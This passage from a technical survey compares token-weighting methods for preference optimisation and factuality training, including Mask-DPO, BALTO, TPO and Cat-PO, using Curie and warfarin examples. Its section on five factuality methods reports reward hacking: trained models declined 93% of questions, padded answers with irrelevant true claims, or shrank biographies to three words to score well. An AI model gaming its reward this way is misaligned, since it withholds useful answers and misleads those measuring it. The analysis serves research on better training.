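AttentionPO beat DPO by about 11 points on Arena-Hard with the Base model and by 12 on AlpacaEval with the Instruct model, but scored slightly lower on the other two tests. OTPO's advantage over DPO was smaller and disappeared in one case. TI-DPO hardly improved on the starting models, in sharp contrast to the results in its own paper. A problem with the implementation or settings could explain this, but neither outside test reproduced its lead over DPO.

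A better token weight also can't correct a wrong label. GAW-PO changes the weights of rejected tokens only, so the false "1943" in the chosen answer of the longer Curie pair keeps its full weight. With AttentionPO, the error may draw strong attention when the model compares the two answers, which would give "1943" a large weight. Because the weight is never negative and the answer is still labelled "chosen", training would then raise the false year's probability more strongly than DPO does.

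## Tying the reward to facts that have been checked

To keep "1943" from gaining probability, someone has to find out that Curie died in 1934. Several methods get this information from an outside labeller, usually another language model, which marks what is true or false in an answer. F-DPO labels whole answers, Mask-DPO labels sentences, and BALTO labels individual tokens.

### Mask-DPO: a truth label for every sentence

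Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write several answers to each question. A second model, ANAH-v2, marked each sentence as correct or hallucinated. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences became the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest share became the rejected one. Training then used DPO's loss, but with a margin that skips two kinds of sentence:

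$$m_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{true sentences of } y_w} \hat r_{w,t} \;-\; \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{false sentences of } y_l} \hat r_{l,t}$$

In the longer Curie pair, "She died in 1943" is no longer rewarded and "She discovered polonium" is no longer penalised. The two opening sentences are still compared on Warsaw versus Paris.

The mask also changes what the model learns from text that both answers share:

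| Sentence | DPO | Mask-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True, opens both answers | cancels | up |
| False, opens both answers | cancels | down |
| True, chosen answer only | up | up |
| False, chosen answer only | up | no direct effect |
| True, rejected answer only | down | no direct effect |
| False, rejected answer only | down | down |

The first two rows show an advantage of Mask-DPO over any method that only compares answers. If both answers open with the same true sentence, it counts the chosen copy and skips the rejected one, so the sentence becomes more likely.

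The mask can still penalise a true fact when it shares a sentence with a false one. Suppose both answers opened with "Marie Curie, born in 1867, grew up in Paris." The mask would drop the sentence from the chosen answer but still penalise it in the rejected one. This would lower the probability of the correct year as well as the wrong city, whereas DPO would have changed neither.

Mask-DPO gives every token in an unmasked sentence a weight of 1, so "in" counts as much as "Warsaw". It can correct whether training makes a fact more or less likely, but it doesn't change how a sentence's reward is divided between factual tokens and function words.

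The training set had 8,046 questions, and the 177 test questions covered topics that were not in it. ANAH-v2 had labelled the training data as well as scoring the answers, so Gu, Zhang and colleagues also scored the answers with a second checker, FActScore, which splits an answer into individual facts.

| | Correct sentences, by ANAH-v2 | Correct facts, by FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4% |
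| DPO on the same pairs | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The two checkers give the answers very different accuracy scores, but by either measure about two thirds of the gain came from DPO on well-labelled pairs and one third from the mask. Across the test set, DPO cut the number of incorrect sentences from 476 to 206, but the number of correct ones also fell, from 461 to 447. Mask-DPO cut the incorrect ones to 161 and raised the correct ones to 548, as we would expect if the mask stopped training from penalising true statements in rejected answers.

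Results were less favourable on biographies, which were not in the training data. The share of correct facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the average number of correct facts per answer fell from 16.8 to 12.2. Incorrect facts fell more, from 31.6 to 15.2. FactTune, an earlier DPO method that labels whole answers, reached 38.0% while keeping 15.9 correct facts per answer.

The model can't have learned the answers to the test questions from the training pairs, because the topics don't overlap. Gu, Zhang and colleagues propose that a model stores related topics close together and confuses them, so correcting one topic also improves its neighbours. As evidence, they report that training on the half of the topics closest to the test topics in the model's own representation gave 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the more distant half. A simpler explanation, which would fit the shorter biographies,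 is that the model learned to leave out claims it was unsure of. The two explanations could both be true.

One control run shows that checked labels aren't enough. The researchers gave the model a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. The chosen answers should have been more accurate, yet after training the model's score fell to 39.4%, ten points below its starting score, and its answers had more than twice as many sentences. It had probably learned to include the kind of detail found in answers written with the document, and then had to supply that detail from memory.

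### BALTO: a label for every token

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *BALTO* that when models answer questions from supplied documents, errors take up very little of an answer. On FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions, wrong tokens made up 2.8% of the average answer from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But when the model wrote eight answers to the same question, at least one contained an error 95% of the time.

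BALTO uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO, so it has no preference pairs. The model writes eight new answers to each prompt, and each token gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability. In GRPO, the standard method that BALTO modifies, every token in an answer has the same advantage, based on how the whole answer scored relative to the other seven. If the reward only records whether an answer is free of errors, and all eight answers contain an error, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

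A labelling model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, first extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares them with the documents. For each unsupported claim, it then picks out the smallest piece of text that makes the claim wrong. If "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" has the wrong percentage, only "11.4%" counts as an error. With $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the advantage is

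$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is wrong}\\[2pt] N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When an answer has no wrong tokens, every advantage is zero, so padding it with more safe claims gains nothing. When an answer has wrong tokens but no supported ones, only the penalty applies.

The chosen answer in the longer Curie pair has one wrong factual token. Suppose the labeller marks just four tokens:

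| Token | Label | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1867 | supported | +1/3 |
| Warsaw | supported | +1/3 |
| two | supported | +1/3 |
| 1943 | wrong | −1 |
| every other token | neither | 0 |

The positive and negative advantages add up to zero, and the function words get nothing.

In practice BALTO is less selective. It isolates the word that makes a claim false, but it credits every token of a supported claim, including the function words. If the labeller marks "born in 1867", "grew up in Warsaw" and "won two Nobel Prizes" as supported, each of the eleven tokens gets 1/11 of the credit, so the "in" before "Warsaw" gets as much as "Warsaw" itself.

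Balanced advantages also don't produce balanced updates. The size of a token's update to the logits is the size of its advantage times $2(1-p)$. If the model gave "1943" a probability of 0.05 and each of the three true tokens 0.90, the penalty produces an update of size 1.9, while the three rewards together produce only 0.2. The penalty doesn't identify the correct year, so "1934" gains most only if it was already the most likely alternative.

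BALTO bases its advantages on the labels rather than on a margin, so style and grammar can't weaken the update to a fact, as they can in DPO.

Li, Guo and colleagues also prove that BALTO's updates are less noisy than whole-answer updates when errors are rare. In an answer with $N^-$ wrong tokens, the absolute advantages add up to at most $2N^-$, so the variance of the update is at most $4(N^-)^2\sigma_g^2$, where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of one token's gradient. With a whole-answer reward on $T$ tokens, the variance is at least $T\sigma_g^2$. BALTO's variance is therefore guaranteed to be lower for a 400-token answer with up to nine wrong tokens. But the proof assumes that every token's gradient has the same variance, which is doubtful because gradients differ so much between tokens predicted with high and low confidence.

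### How much the choice of tokens adds

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Each cell shows the percentage of answers with no unsupported claims, followed by the percentage with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer. The GRPO run rewarded each answer for its share of supported claims.

| | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 68.2 / – | 40.4 / – | 34.6 / – |
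| DPO | 72.8 / 84.0 | 52.4 / 11.6 | 41.4 / 60.2 |
| GRPO | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

BALTO had the fewest answers with errors on all three datasets. GRPO, which used the same labeller but did not assign credit to individual tokens, achieved about nine tenths or more of that improvement. Assigning credit to individual tokens added between 0.8 and 6.4 points.

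DPO did badly here, especially on RAGTruth, where only 11.6% of its answers kept as many claims as before. Li, Guo and colleagues made the preference pairs by correcting errors in the model's own answers. Training on such similar pairs tends to cause likelihood displacement, although the paper doesn't test whether this explains DPO's poor results.

An error here means a claim that the supplied document doesn't support, whether or not the claim is true. ConFiQA deliberately supplies documents that contradict real facts, so if a document wrongly said that Curie was born in Paris, BALTO would reward "Paris".

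On FinLLM-Eval, BALTO raised the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model's share of error-free answers from 57.1% to 88.7%, but only 42.1% of answers kept as many claims as before. The paper multiplies these two percentages to get an overall score, and the untrained model scores higher than BALTO on two of the three datasets. This comparison somewhat favours the untrained model, which automatically gets a full score for the number of claims because its own answers set the standard.

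The same labelling model supplied the training labels and most of the scores. A test on MT-RAG, a set of conversations with reference answers, avoids this weakness by measuring how much a response's wording overlaps with the reference. The score on one such measure, ROUGE-L, rose from 23.6 to 28.4 with BALTO and to 26.3 with GRPO.

Variants of BALTO on FinLLM-Eval give a better idea of what the token labels contribute:

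| Variant, 8B model | No unsupported claims | As many claims as before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| Half the reward for supported tokens | 87.5 | 43.4 |
| Twice the reward for supported tokens | 90.2 | 54.1 |
| No reward for supported tokens | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| Fixed reward of 1 for supported tokens | 49.6 | 77.4 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 |

With a fixed reward of +1 for each supported token and −1 for each wrong one, an answer with 60 supported tokens and 3 wrong ones gets +60 for the supported tokens and only −3 for the wrong ones. This trains the model to make many claims and only weakly discourages false ones.

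The last row is the most relevant to function words. In that variant, "She died in" would get the same penalty as "1943". Spreading the penalty over the whole claim lowered accuracy by ten points and content by eleven, even though the labeller, data and training method stayed the same. This is some of the best evidence that credit on the words around a fact interferes with learning the fact. The comparison is slightly confounded, because a longer penalised span increases $N^-$ and therefore the reward for every supported token in the answer.

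### When the labels are wrong

Li, Guo and colleagues had people check the labeller on 90 samples. Of the claims it marked as unsupported, 81.3% were in fact unsupported, so nearly one in five penalties fell on a claim that the documents supported. It caught 92.4% of the unsupported claims. When it correctly identified one, its precision in locating the incorrect tokens was 94.6%.

The researchers corrupted the labels on purpose to test how much labelling mistakes matter. Ignoring a fifth of the wrong tokens lowered the share of error-free answers from 92.5% to 87.5%. Marking a fifth of the supported tokens as wrong lowered it to 76.5%, and the share of answers with as many claims as before fell from 57.9% to 43.4%.

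The paper concludes that false alarms do more damage than missed errors, but its two tests didn't involve equal numbers of mistakes. In an answer with 60 supported tokens and 3 wrong ones, flipping a fifth of the labels on wrong tokens changes less than one label, while flipping a fifth on supported tokens changes twelve. False alarms would then outnumber real errors four to one, a much worse ratio than the labeller actually produces. An experiment would have to flip the same number of labels in each direction to show which kind of mistake is worse.

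Mask-DPO's results also depended on the labeller. FactTune, which uses ordinary DPO on pairs built with FActScore, reached 56.8% on the ANAH questions, compared with 68.4% for DPO on pairs labelled by ANAH-v2. That 11.6-point difference is larger than the 9.1 points the mask added. Some of it may arise because ANAH-v2 also scored the answers, which would favour a model trained on its labels. But training on the ANAH-v2 pairs also gave slightly better results when FActScore was the scorer, so better labels are probably part of the reason.

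### TPO: checking words against a picture

For questions about images, a method can test without a fact-checker whether a word depends on the image. *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TPO, which adds noise to the image and measures how far each token's logit falls. This fall, $s_t$, is large for words the model couldn't have predicted from the text alone.

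They also averaged this score by word class. In the reference answers for one test set, it was 1.83 for nouns and adjectives and 0.90 for all other tokens. The score measures dependence on the image, not reward, but the result supports the idea that content words carry more of the evidence.

TPO converts the score into a factor $c_t$, equal to $0.5+\sigma(s_t)$ in the chosen answer and $1.5-\sigma(s_t)$ in the rejected one. The reward of a token is then

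$$\hat r_t + \beta\log\frac{c_t^{\theta}}{c_t^{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is DPO's implicit reward for the token, with the image as part of the prompt, and the superscripts show which model produced the score. The paper describes $c_t$ as multiplying the token's probability, but the logarithm turns that product into a sum. TPO therefore adds a bonus when a token depends on the image more than it did in the reference model, rather than giving more weight to all tokens that depend on the image.

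This bonus doesn't favour nouns. In a chosen answer, $c_t$ can't exceed 1.5. For a noun with the average score of 1.83, $c_t$ starts at 1.36, so the bonus before multiplication by β can reach only 0.10. For a token with a score of 0.90, $c_t$ starts at 1.21 and the bonus can reach 0.21, about twice as much. The measured changes fit this calculation. After training, the average score on the reference answers had risen by 3.89 for nouns and adjectives and by 3.97 for everything else. TPO made the whole answer more sensitive to the image, function words as much as the rest.

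TPO still reduced hallucinations more than DPO did. On MMHal-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model hallucinated in 61.5% of its answers before either method was applied, 58.3% after DPO and 51.0% after TPO. For Qwen2-VL 7B, the rate was 28.1% after DPO and 18.8% after TPO. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so the gap between DPO and TPO for LLaVA is seven answers. Reversing the direction of the bonus raised LLaVA's rate to 64.6%, which suggests that the improvement came from greater dependence on the image.

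### Cat-PO: weights from the picture

*Cat-PO* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) weights each token using three signals from the model itself: how strongly the token attends to the image, how concentrated that attention is, and how similar the token's vector is to the part of the image it attends to. It combines these into a score $s_t$ and applies a hyperbolic tangent to get a number $T_t$ between 0 and 1. The token's weight is $\lambda+T_t$ in the chosen answer and $\lambda+1-T_t$ in the rejected one, where $\lambda$ is a constant.

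In a published example, the similarity to the image was 0.160 for "the" and 0.673 for "laptop". If similarity were the whole score, the weights would be:

| Token | Weight in a chosen answer | Weight in a rejected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the | λ + 0.16 | λ + 0.84 |
| laptop | λ + 0.59 | λ + 0.41 |

Cat-PO reverses the weights in rejected answers because an invented object should have little connection to the picture and so deserves a larger penalty. But function words also have little connection to the picture, so in a rejected answer "the" gets more weight than a correctly named laptop. When the preferred and rejected answers both contain "the" in similar contexts, the two updates no longer cancel, and the net update lowers the probability of "the".

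On MMHal-Bench, Cat-PO lowered LLaVA's hallucination rate to 42.0%, but much of this reduction may not come from the token weights. Cat-PO also penalises moving away from the reference model, and without that penalty the rate was 53.0%, only 5.3 points lower than with DPO. Zheng and colleagues don't report a run with the penalty and equal token weights, so we can't tell how much the penalty would have achieved alone.

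Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from Cat-PO when they tested it on Qwen3-VL models as a baseline for their rival method in *Beyond Reward Scoring*. Cat-PO changed the average score across eight measures of safety, helpfulness and general ability by −1.3 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, +0.1 for the 4-billion model and +0.2 for the 8-billion model. DPO changed it by +3.4, −0.2 and +0.4 respectively.

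None of these eight measures is a hallucination benchmark. About three quarters of the training pairs were about helpfulness and the rest were about safety, whereas Zheng and colleagues had used pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections to image descriptions. The comparison therefore doesn't contradict their hallucination results, but it suggests that weighting words by their connection to the image helps little when the preference is about something else.

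### Five factuality methods on one benchmark

Each of these methods comes from a paper with its own choice of models, data and tests. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to remove those differences for five other methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. FactAlign is the closest to Mask-DPO because it trains on truth labels for both sentences and whole answers.

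They first rebuilt each method in its original setting. Then they used each of the five to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested the resulting models on two sets of short questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of prompts that call for long answers. For the long answers, the VeriScore tool extracted the claims and checked each one against ten web search results.

None of the published results reproduced in full, and none of the methods made the common model substantially more factual. FactAlign's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.6% before training to 43.5%, which isn't a significant difference, and the share of supported claims in its biographies fell from 35.1% to 34.3%. FactGRPO and FAITH lost about 18 and 25 points on TruthfulQA. The only two statistically significant improvements were on biographies after irrelevant claims were filtered out. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on a measure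 that combines precision with the number of supported claims, and FAITH's precision rose, but its biographies had shrunk to a few words.

Amatya and colleagues used less compute than the original papers. They trained small adapters instead of the full models, ran each method once, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training. But when they tested FactAlign's released model, it made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from. The failure of their smaller runs is therefore weak evidence against sentence-level labels.

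The analysis of the rewards is more damaging, because much of it follows from the formulas. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, attempting the question gives an average reward of $3p-1$, so declining gives a higher reward whenever $p$ is below two thirds. The SimpleQA score of KnowRL's released model rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but that score leaves out questions the model declines. The share of declined questions rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers out of 500 fell from nine to two.

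FactGRPO's main reward is $S/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the number of claims and $S$ the number of supported ones. Five supported claims out of ten earn 0.45 and fifty out of a hundred earn 0.50, so a longer answer earns slightly more at the same accuracy. The formula also counts supported claims that are irrelevant to the question. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. A separate relevance term in the reward was too weak to prevent this.

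FAITH has the opposite problem. Its reward model accepts an answer if the reference answer contains it, so a fragment can pass as correct. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. The biographies were already three words long before reinforcement learning began, so most of the drop came from the first stage of training, which used short reference answers.

These rewards all include a fact check, but they still credit length, irrelevant detail or silence. The check establishes whether a claim is true, and the reward formula then determines how much the model gains by making it.

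The checks are also less reliable when they reject a claim than when they accept one. Two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims that VeriScore had already labelled. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no evidence for it. If these labels determined token rewards, about a third of the penalties would fall on supported claims.

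## When function words decide the answer

A fact check can trace an error to a function word as easily as to a date. The answers in each of these pairs differ in one function word:

| Preferred | Rejected |
| --- | --- |
| Stop taking warfarin five days before surgery. | Stop taking warfarin five days after surgery. |
| Take ibuprofen or naproxen for the pain. | Take ibuprofen and naproxen for the pain. |
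| You must fast before a general anaesthetic. | You may fast before a general anaesthetic. |

Warfarin slows clotting, so a patient who follows the rejected advice risks heavy bleeding during the operation. Ibuprofen and naproxen are similar drugs that people shouldn't take together. The drug names and the number of days match within each pair, so the preposition, conjunction or auxiliary verb is the factual token. A model trained with a method that ignored function words would learn almost nothing from these pairs.

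Averages by word class hide the cases where a function word decides the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that models settle on prepositions earlier than on nouns, but their average for prepositions combines routine uses of "of" with any "before" that changes a medical instruction.

A function word's internal vector also depends on its surroundings. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) tested how well the vectors of individual words reveal the specialty of the abstract they come from. In models such as ModernBERT, function words were much less informative than nouns in the early layers but almost as informative in the later ones. These models read the text on both sides of a word, and the test measured information about topic rather than truth. Still, the result suggests that a rule based on later-layer vectors can use information about context that a word list lacks.

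### Small words that redirect an answer

A function word can also matter because of what the model writes after it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5, now an old model, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They took one answer to each question and, at each token, substituted every alternative that the model gave at least a 5% probability. They then had the model finish the answer 30 times from each substitution.

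In a maths problem whose correct answer is 21, after the model wrote "weekly consumption", its most likely final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by". Both answers are wrong, but neither token is an error at that point. The choice of token changed the answer by changing the rest of the calculation.

Such a word can deserve credit in DPO too. At the optimum, a token's implicit reward is how much it changes the likely quality of the answer, so a seemingly unimportant "by" should gain reward if it usually leads to a better solution. Bigelow and colleagues analysed only 30 questions from each of seven datasets, and many of the turning points they found were names or numbers, so their experiment doesn't show how often function words have this effect.

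### Evidence from problems with checkable answers

Most research on which words influence a solution uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than preference optimisation. The model writes new solutions during training, a program checks each final answer, and standard versions of the method give every token in a solution the same credit. Solutions are not paired with rejected ones, so there are no matching words to cancel out and no margin for function words to widen. The results can therefore show which words matter to a solution, but not how DPO divides its reward among tokens.

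*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* measured entropy at more than a million positions in solutions by Qwen3-8B. Entropy was below 0.01 at more than half of the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth. Among words that occurred more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy included "since", "because", "unless" and "however". The first three are conjunctions, which are function words, but they often mark the point where the model chooses its next step.

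The researchers then trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on every token, this raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 61.4% to 64.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model, but barely changed it for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80% of tokens made it much worse than training on all of them.

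A later paper, *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), ran the same selection rule as a baseline and found no benefit over Clip-Higher, a method that trains on every token. The two tied at 51.5% on a 32-billion-parameter model, and on a 14-billion-parameter model the selection rule scored 55.9% against Clip-Higher's 56.2%. High-entropy tokens may hold most of the useful signal, but training only on them doesn't reliably help.

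Huang, Xu and colleagues also describe the high-entropy tokens differently. They found that common "functional terms" and formatting characters dominated the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy in solutions from Qwen3-14B-Base. Their examples of functional terms, "sqrt" and "times", are mathematical notation, not grammatical function words. "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" appeared instead among the 1% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

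The two papers used different models, but they also seem to have counted differently. The first ranked words by their average entropy, while the second looked at which tokens made up the top 1% by entropy. Suppose "because" occurs 1,000 times, 300 of them at high-entropy positions, and a line break occurs 100,000 times, 2,000 of them at such positions. "Because" would have a much higher average entropy, but line breaks would outnumber it almost seven to one among the high-entropy tokens.

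A low-probability token can also appear at a low-entropy position, because entropy depends on the model's whole distribution at that position and not on which token it picks. If a model gives "So" a probability of 0.97 and "But" 0.01, the position has low entropy, but a "But" that appears there is still a low-probability token.

Huang, Xu and colleagues used this difference in a method called Lp-Reg. Ordinary training penalises every token in a wrong solution, including a "Wait" that began a sensible attempt to recheck the work. Lp-Reg protects low-probability tokens in wrong solutions, except those so improbable that they are likely to be noise. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2% with Lp-Reg and 57.4% without the protection. Protecting the highest-entropy tokens instead didn't improve performance, and removing the noise filter made training collapse. DPO carries a similar risk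 because it penalises a reasonable "but" in a rejected answer along with the mistake.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Token Hidden Reward*, tried to measure each token's influence more directly. For a token $y'$ in any solution and a token $y$ in a correct one, they calculated

$$\langle e_{y}-p,\; e_{y'}-p'\rangle\,\langle h, h'\rangle$$

Here $e_y$ has a 1 in the position for $y$ and zeros elsewhere, $p$ contains the model's next-token probabilities, and $h$ is the vector representing the preceding text. The primed symbols are the same quantities for $y'$. The product is the inner product of the two tokens' gradients with respect to the final weight matrix, so it resembles the comparison behind GAW-PO's context-dependent weights. A token's score is the sum of its products with tokens in correct solutions minus the sum of its products with tokens in wrong ones.

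A few tokens had most of the influence, and training on those alone worked about as well as training on every token. In a typical solution, about 90% of the influential tokens were also high-entropy. Much of this overlap follows from the formula, because $e_{y'}-p'$ is close to zero for any token the model predicts confidently. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that uncertain words matter more to the reasoning.

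### How far function words move

The best figures by word class come from *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which sorted about 3.4 million tokens from maths training into its eight categories. For each token, it divided the probability under the policy being updated by the probability under the policy that wrote the solution. It then averaged how far this ratio was from 1:

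| Category | Average distance from 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning connectives, such as "since" and "because" | 0.056 |
| Reasoning actions, such as "we", "can" and "suppose" | 0.052 |
| Mathematical nouns and adjectives | 0.047 |
| Other words and word pieces | 0.040 |
| Function words | 0.038 |
| All tokens | 0.028 |
| Single-letter variables | 0.024 |
| Formatting | 0.022 |
| Numbers and operators | 0.018 |

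The probabilities of function words therefore moved 38% further than the average token's, and more than twice as far as those of numbers. The figures don't show whether the words became more or less likely, or whether the change improved the solution. They also aren't implicit rewards, because they measure change from a recent version of the policy, whereas DPO compares the policy with a frozen reference model.

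The paper also defines function words more narrowly than a linguist would. It leaves out words such as "because", "we" and "can", which it counts in the two reasoning categories in the table. Both categories moved further than function words did, so a broader definition would probably raise the function-word average.

The figure for numbers is probably low because of the kind of text. Much of a maths solution consists of digits and symbols copied from an earlier line, which are even easier to predict than most prepositions. They lower the average for all tokens, which makes function words look active by comparison. In a biography, where the model has to recall a year such as "1867", numbers could easily move further than function words.

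The paper proposes a method that gives a token more weight if the tokens after it have become more likely. It multiplies the token's own ratio by the ratios of the next few tokens, and limits this extra factor to between 0.8 and 1.4. In one of its examples, "Since the pattern repeats every 3 exponents", the word "Since" gets the maximum factor of 1.4. So do "the" and "every", because all of the factor comes from a large rise in the probability of "ex", the first piece of "exponents". The paper presents the factor on "Since" as extra weight on a causal connective, but the method gives credit to a whole stretch of text without identifying which word in it mattered.

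### Mistakes the model is sure of

Some of the words that ruin a solution are ones the model was almost certain to write. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, had seven models solve maths problems and restarted each solution 64 times after every token. The share of restarts that reached the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point. If $\hat p_{t-1}$ and $\hat p_t$ are the estimates before and after a token, the token is a "cliff" when

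$$\hat p_{t-1}-\hat p_t > 0.1 + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_t$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_t$ is the standard error of the difference. The second term prevents random variation between restarts from producing false cliffs.

While factoring 1,092 into primes, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations from there were wrong. Across the same model's failed solutions to grade-school problems, restarting just before the first cliff token gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 23% when restarting just after it.

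Ko and colleagues called a token deterministic if it was the model's most probable token and the entropy was below 0.056, which requires a probability of about 0.99 or more. Such tokens made up 48% of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B and 9% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Deterministic tokens are so common that each one was still less likely than other tokens to be a cliff (about 40% as likely in Qwen3-8B).

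A rule that keeps only uncertain tokens would therefore miss between a tenth and a half of these failures. In both the Qwen and Llama families, the missed share grew with model size. This may be a smaller loss than it seems, because when Ko and colleagues ran DPO on single tokens at the cliffs, training at deterministic cliffs improved accuracy less than training at uncertain ones.

A smaller experiment suggests that some confident mistakes are function words. In *Beyond the Fork*, Cui (2025) looked for tokens that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted confidently while a stronger model strongly disagreed. The list included "To" and "First", which can commit a solution to a particular approach. Cui ranked tokens by disagreement divided by entropy, which greatly inflates the scores of tokens with near-zero entropy, so the high rank of these two words doesn't show how much harm they did.

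*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a way to train on decisive tokens without weighting every word. Phi-4's developers searched for "pivotal" tokens, which sharply change the chance of a correct answer, and noted that these are distinct from low-probability tokens. They then built DPO pairs in which the prompt includes the answer up to the pivotal token, and the chosen and rejected answers are one token each. The whole margin therefore comes from the decisive token, whether it is a function word like "before" or a fact like "1867".

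### Four rules on the medical pairs

The pairs at the start of this section show what different weighting rules would do with a decisive function word. Suppose the model gives the differing words these probabilities:

| Preferred / rejected word | Probabilities | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| before / after | 0.90 / 0.08 | 0.38 |
| or / and | 0.20 / 0.78 | 0.59 |
| must / may | 0.30 / 0.10 | 1.56 |

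The figures are invented. In the first two rows, one other word has the remaining probability of 0.02. In the third, three words such as "should" share the remaining 0.60 equally. The next table shows which words each rule would keep. The entropy cut-off is 0.672, as in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, and a confidence cut-off of 0.7 stands in for ConfPO's average.

| Pair | Fixed list | Entropy | Confidence | Effect on the verdict |
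| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before / after | neither | neither | after | both |
| or / and | neither | neither | or | both |
| must / may | neither | both | both | both |

A fixed list that removes all function words fails on every pair. Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem, because the same word can be decisive in one sentence and routine in another. "Before" decides the warfarin answer but adds little to "as mentioned before". "Since" introduces a date in "since 1867" and a reason in "since the pattern repeats". The importance of formatting also depends on context. Zhao and colleagues found that line breaks gained credit in poetry.

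Entropy is a poor guide when grammar allows only a few candidates. A choice between two words has an entropy of at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so it passes the cut-off only if the probabilities are split more evenly than about 60 to 40. A name has many more alternatives. If the right name has a probability of 0.60 and forty others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.15, even though the right name is as probable as the preferred preposition in a 60-to-40 split. The cut-off comes from one model's maths solutions and would differ elsewhere, but any entropy rule selects positions with many candidates more readily than those with two.

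Confidence works better on these pairs than the table suggests. The two words compete for probability at the same position, so they can't both be above 0.5, and the rule keeps at least one of them. Keeping one preserves most of the push. With both words in the loss, DPO pushes the logit of "before" up by 1 and that of "after" down by 1, leaving out the shared factor. With only the rejected word, "after", in the loss, it pushes "before" up by 0.90 and "after" down by 0.92, because probability taken from one word goes mostly to the other. In the ibuprofen pair, keeping only "or" preserves about four fifths of the push.

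This protection disappears if the answers diverge before the decisive word. A model might give "before" a probability of 0.9 in "Stop taking warfarin five days before surgery" and give "after" the same probability in "Your last warfarin tablet should be five days after surgery". The confidence rule would then drop both words, and the model would learn little from the pair about when to stop the drug.

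The remaining rule weights a word by how much replacing it in context would change the verdict. It gives "before" a high weight in the warfarin answer and the second "in" a low weight in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". The replacement must be a word the model might plausibly have written. Otherwise, every function word would seem decisive, since any rater would reject nonsense like "born after Warsaw".

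How the rule samples replacements also matters. Suppose the right word always earns a good verdict, the wrong word never does, and the model gives the right word a probability $p$. If the replacements come from the model's own probabilities, the average size of the change in the expected verdict is

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.5 when the model is evenly split but only 0.02 when it gives the right word a probability of 0.01, so a confident mistake would get almost no weight. Comparing the two words directly gives a difference of 1 in both cases.

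A weighting rule should therefore depend on how much the verdict changes between plausible words in the same context. It doesn't need to reduce the weight of tokens the model is confident about, since the gradient already shrinks as a token's probability approaches 1. Word class and confidence can help decide which words to test first, but neither should set the weight by itself.

The effect is hard to measure. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 solutions, about 2.5 GPU-hours each, on problems where a program could check the answer. Medical advice requires a knowledgeable rater. If the rater doesn't know when to stop warfarin, swapping "before" and "after" may not change the verdict, and the decisive word would then get no weight.

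Testing one word at a time can also miss facts that an answer states twice. In "Take ibuprofen or naproxen, never both", the word "or" and the warning "never both" each tell the reader not to combine the drugs. A rater might accept the answer with "or" changed to "and", or with the warning removed, so both parts would seem unimportant. But making both changes would produce "Take ibuprofen and naproxen", which is dangerous advice.
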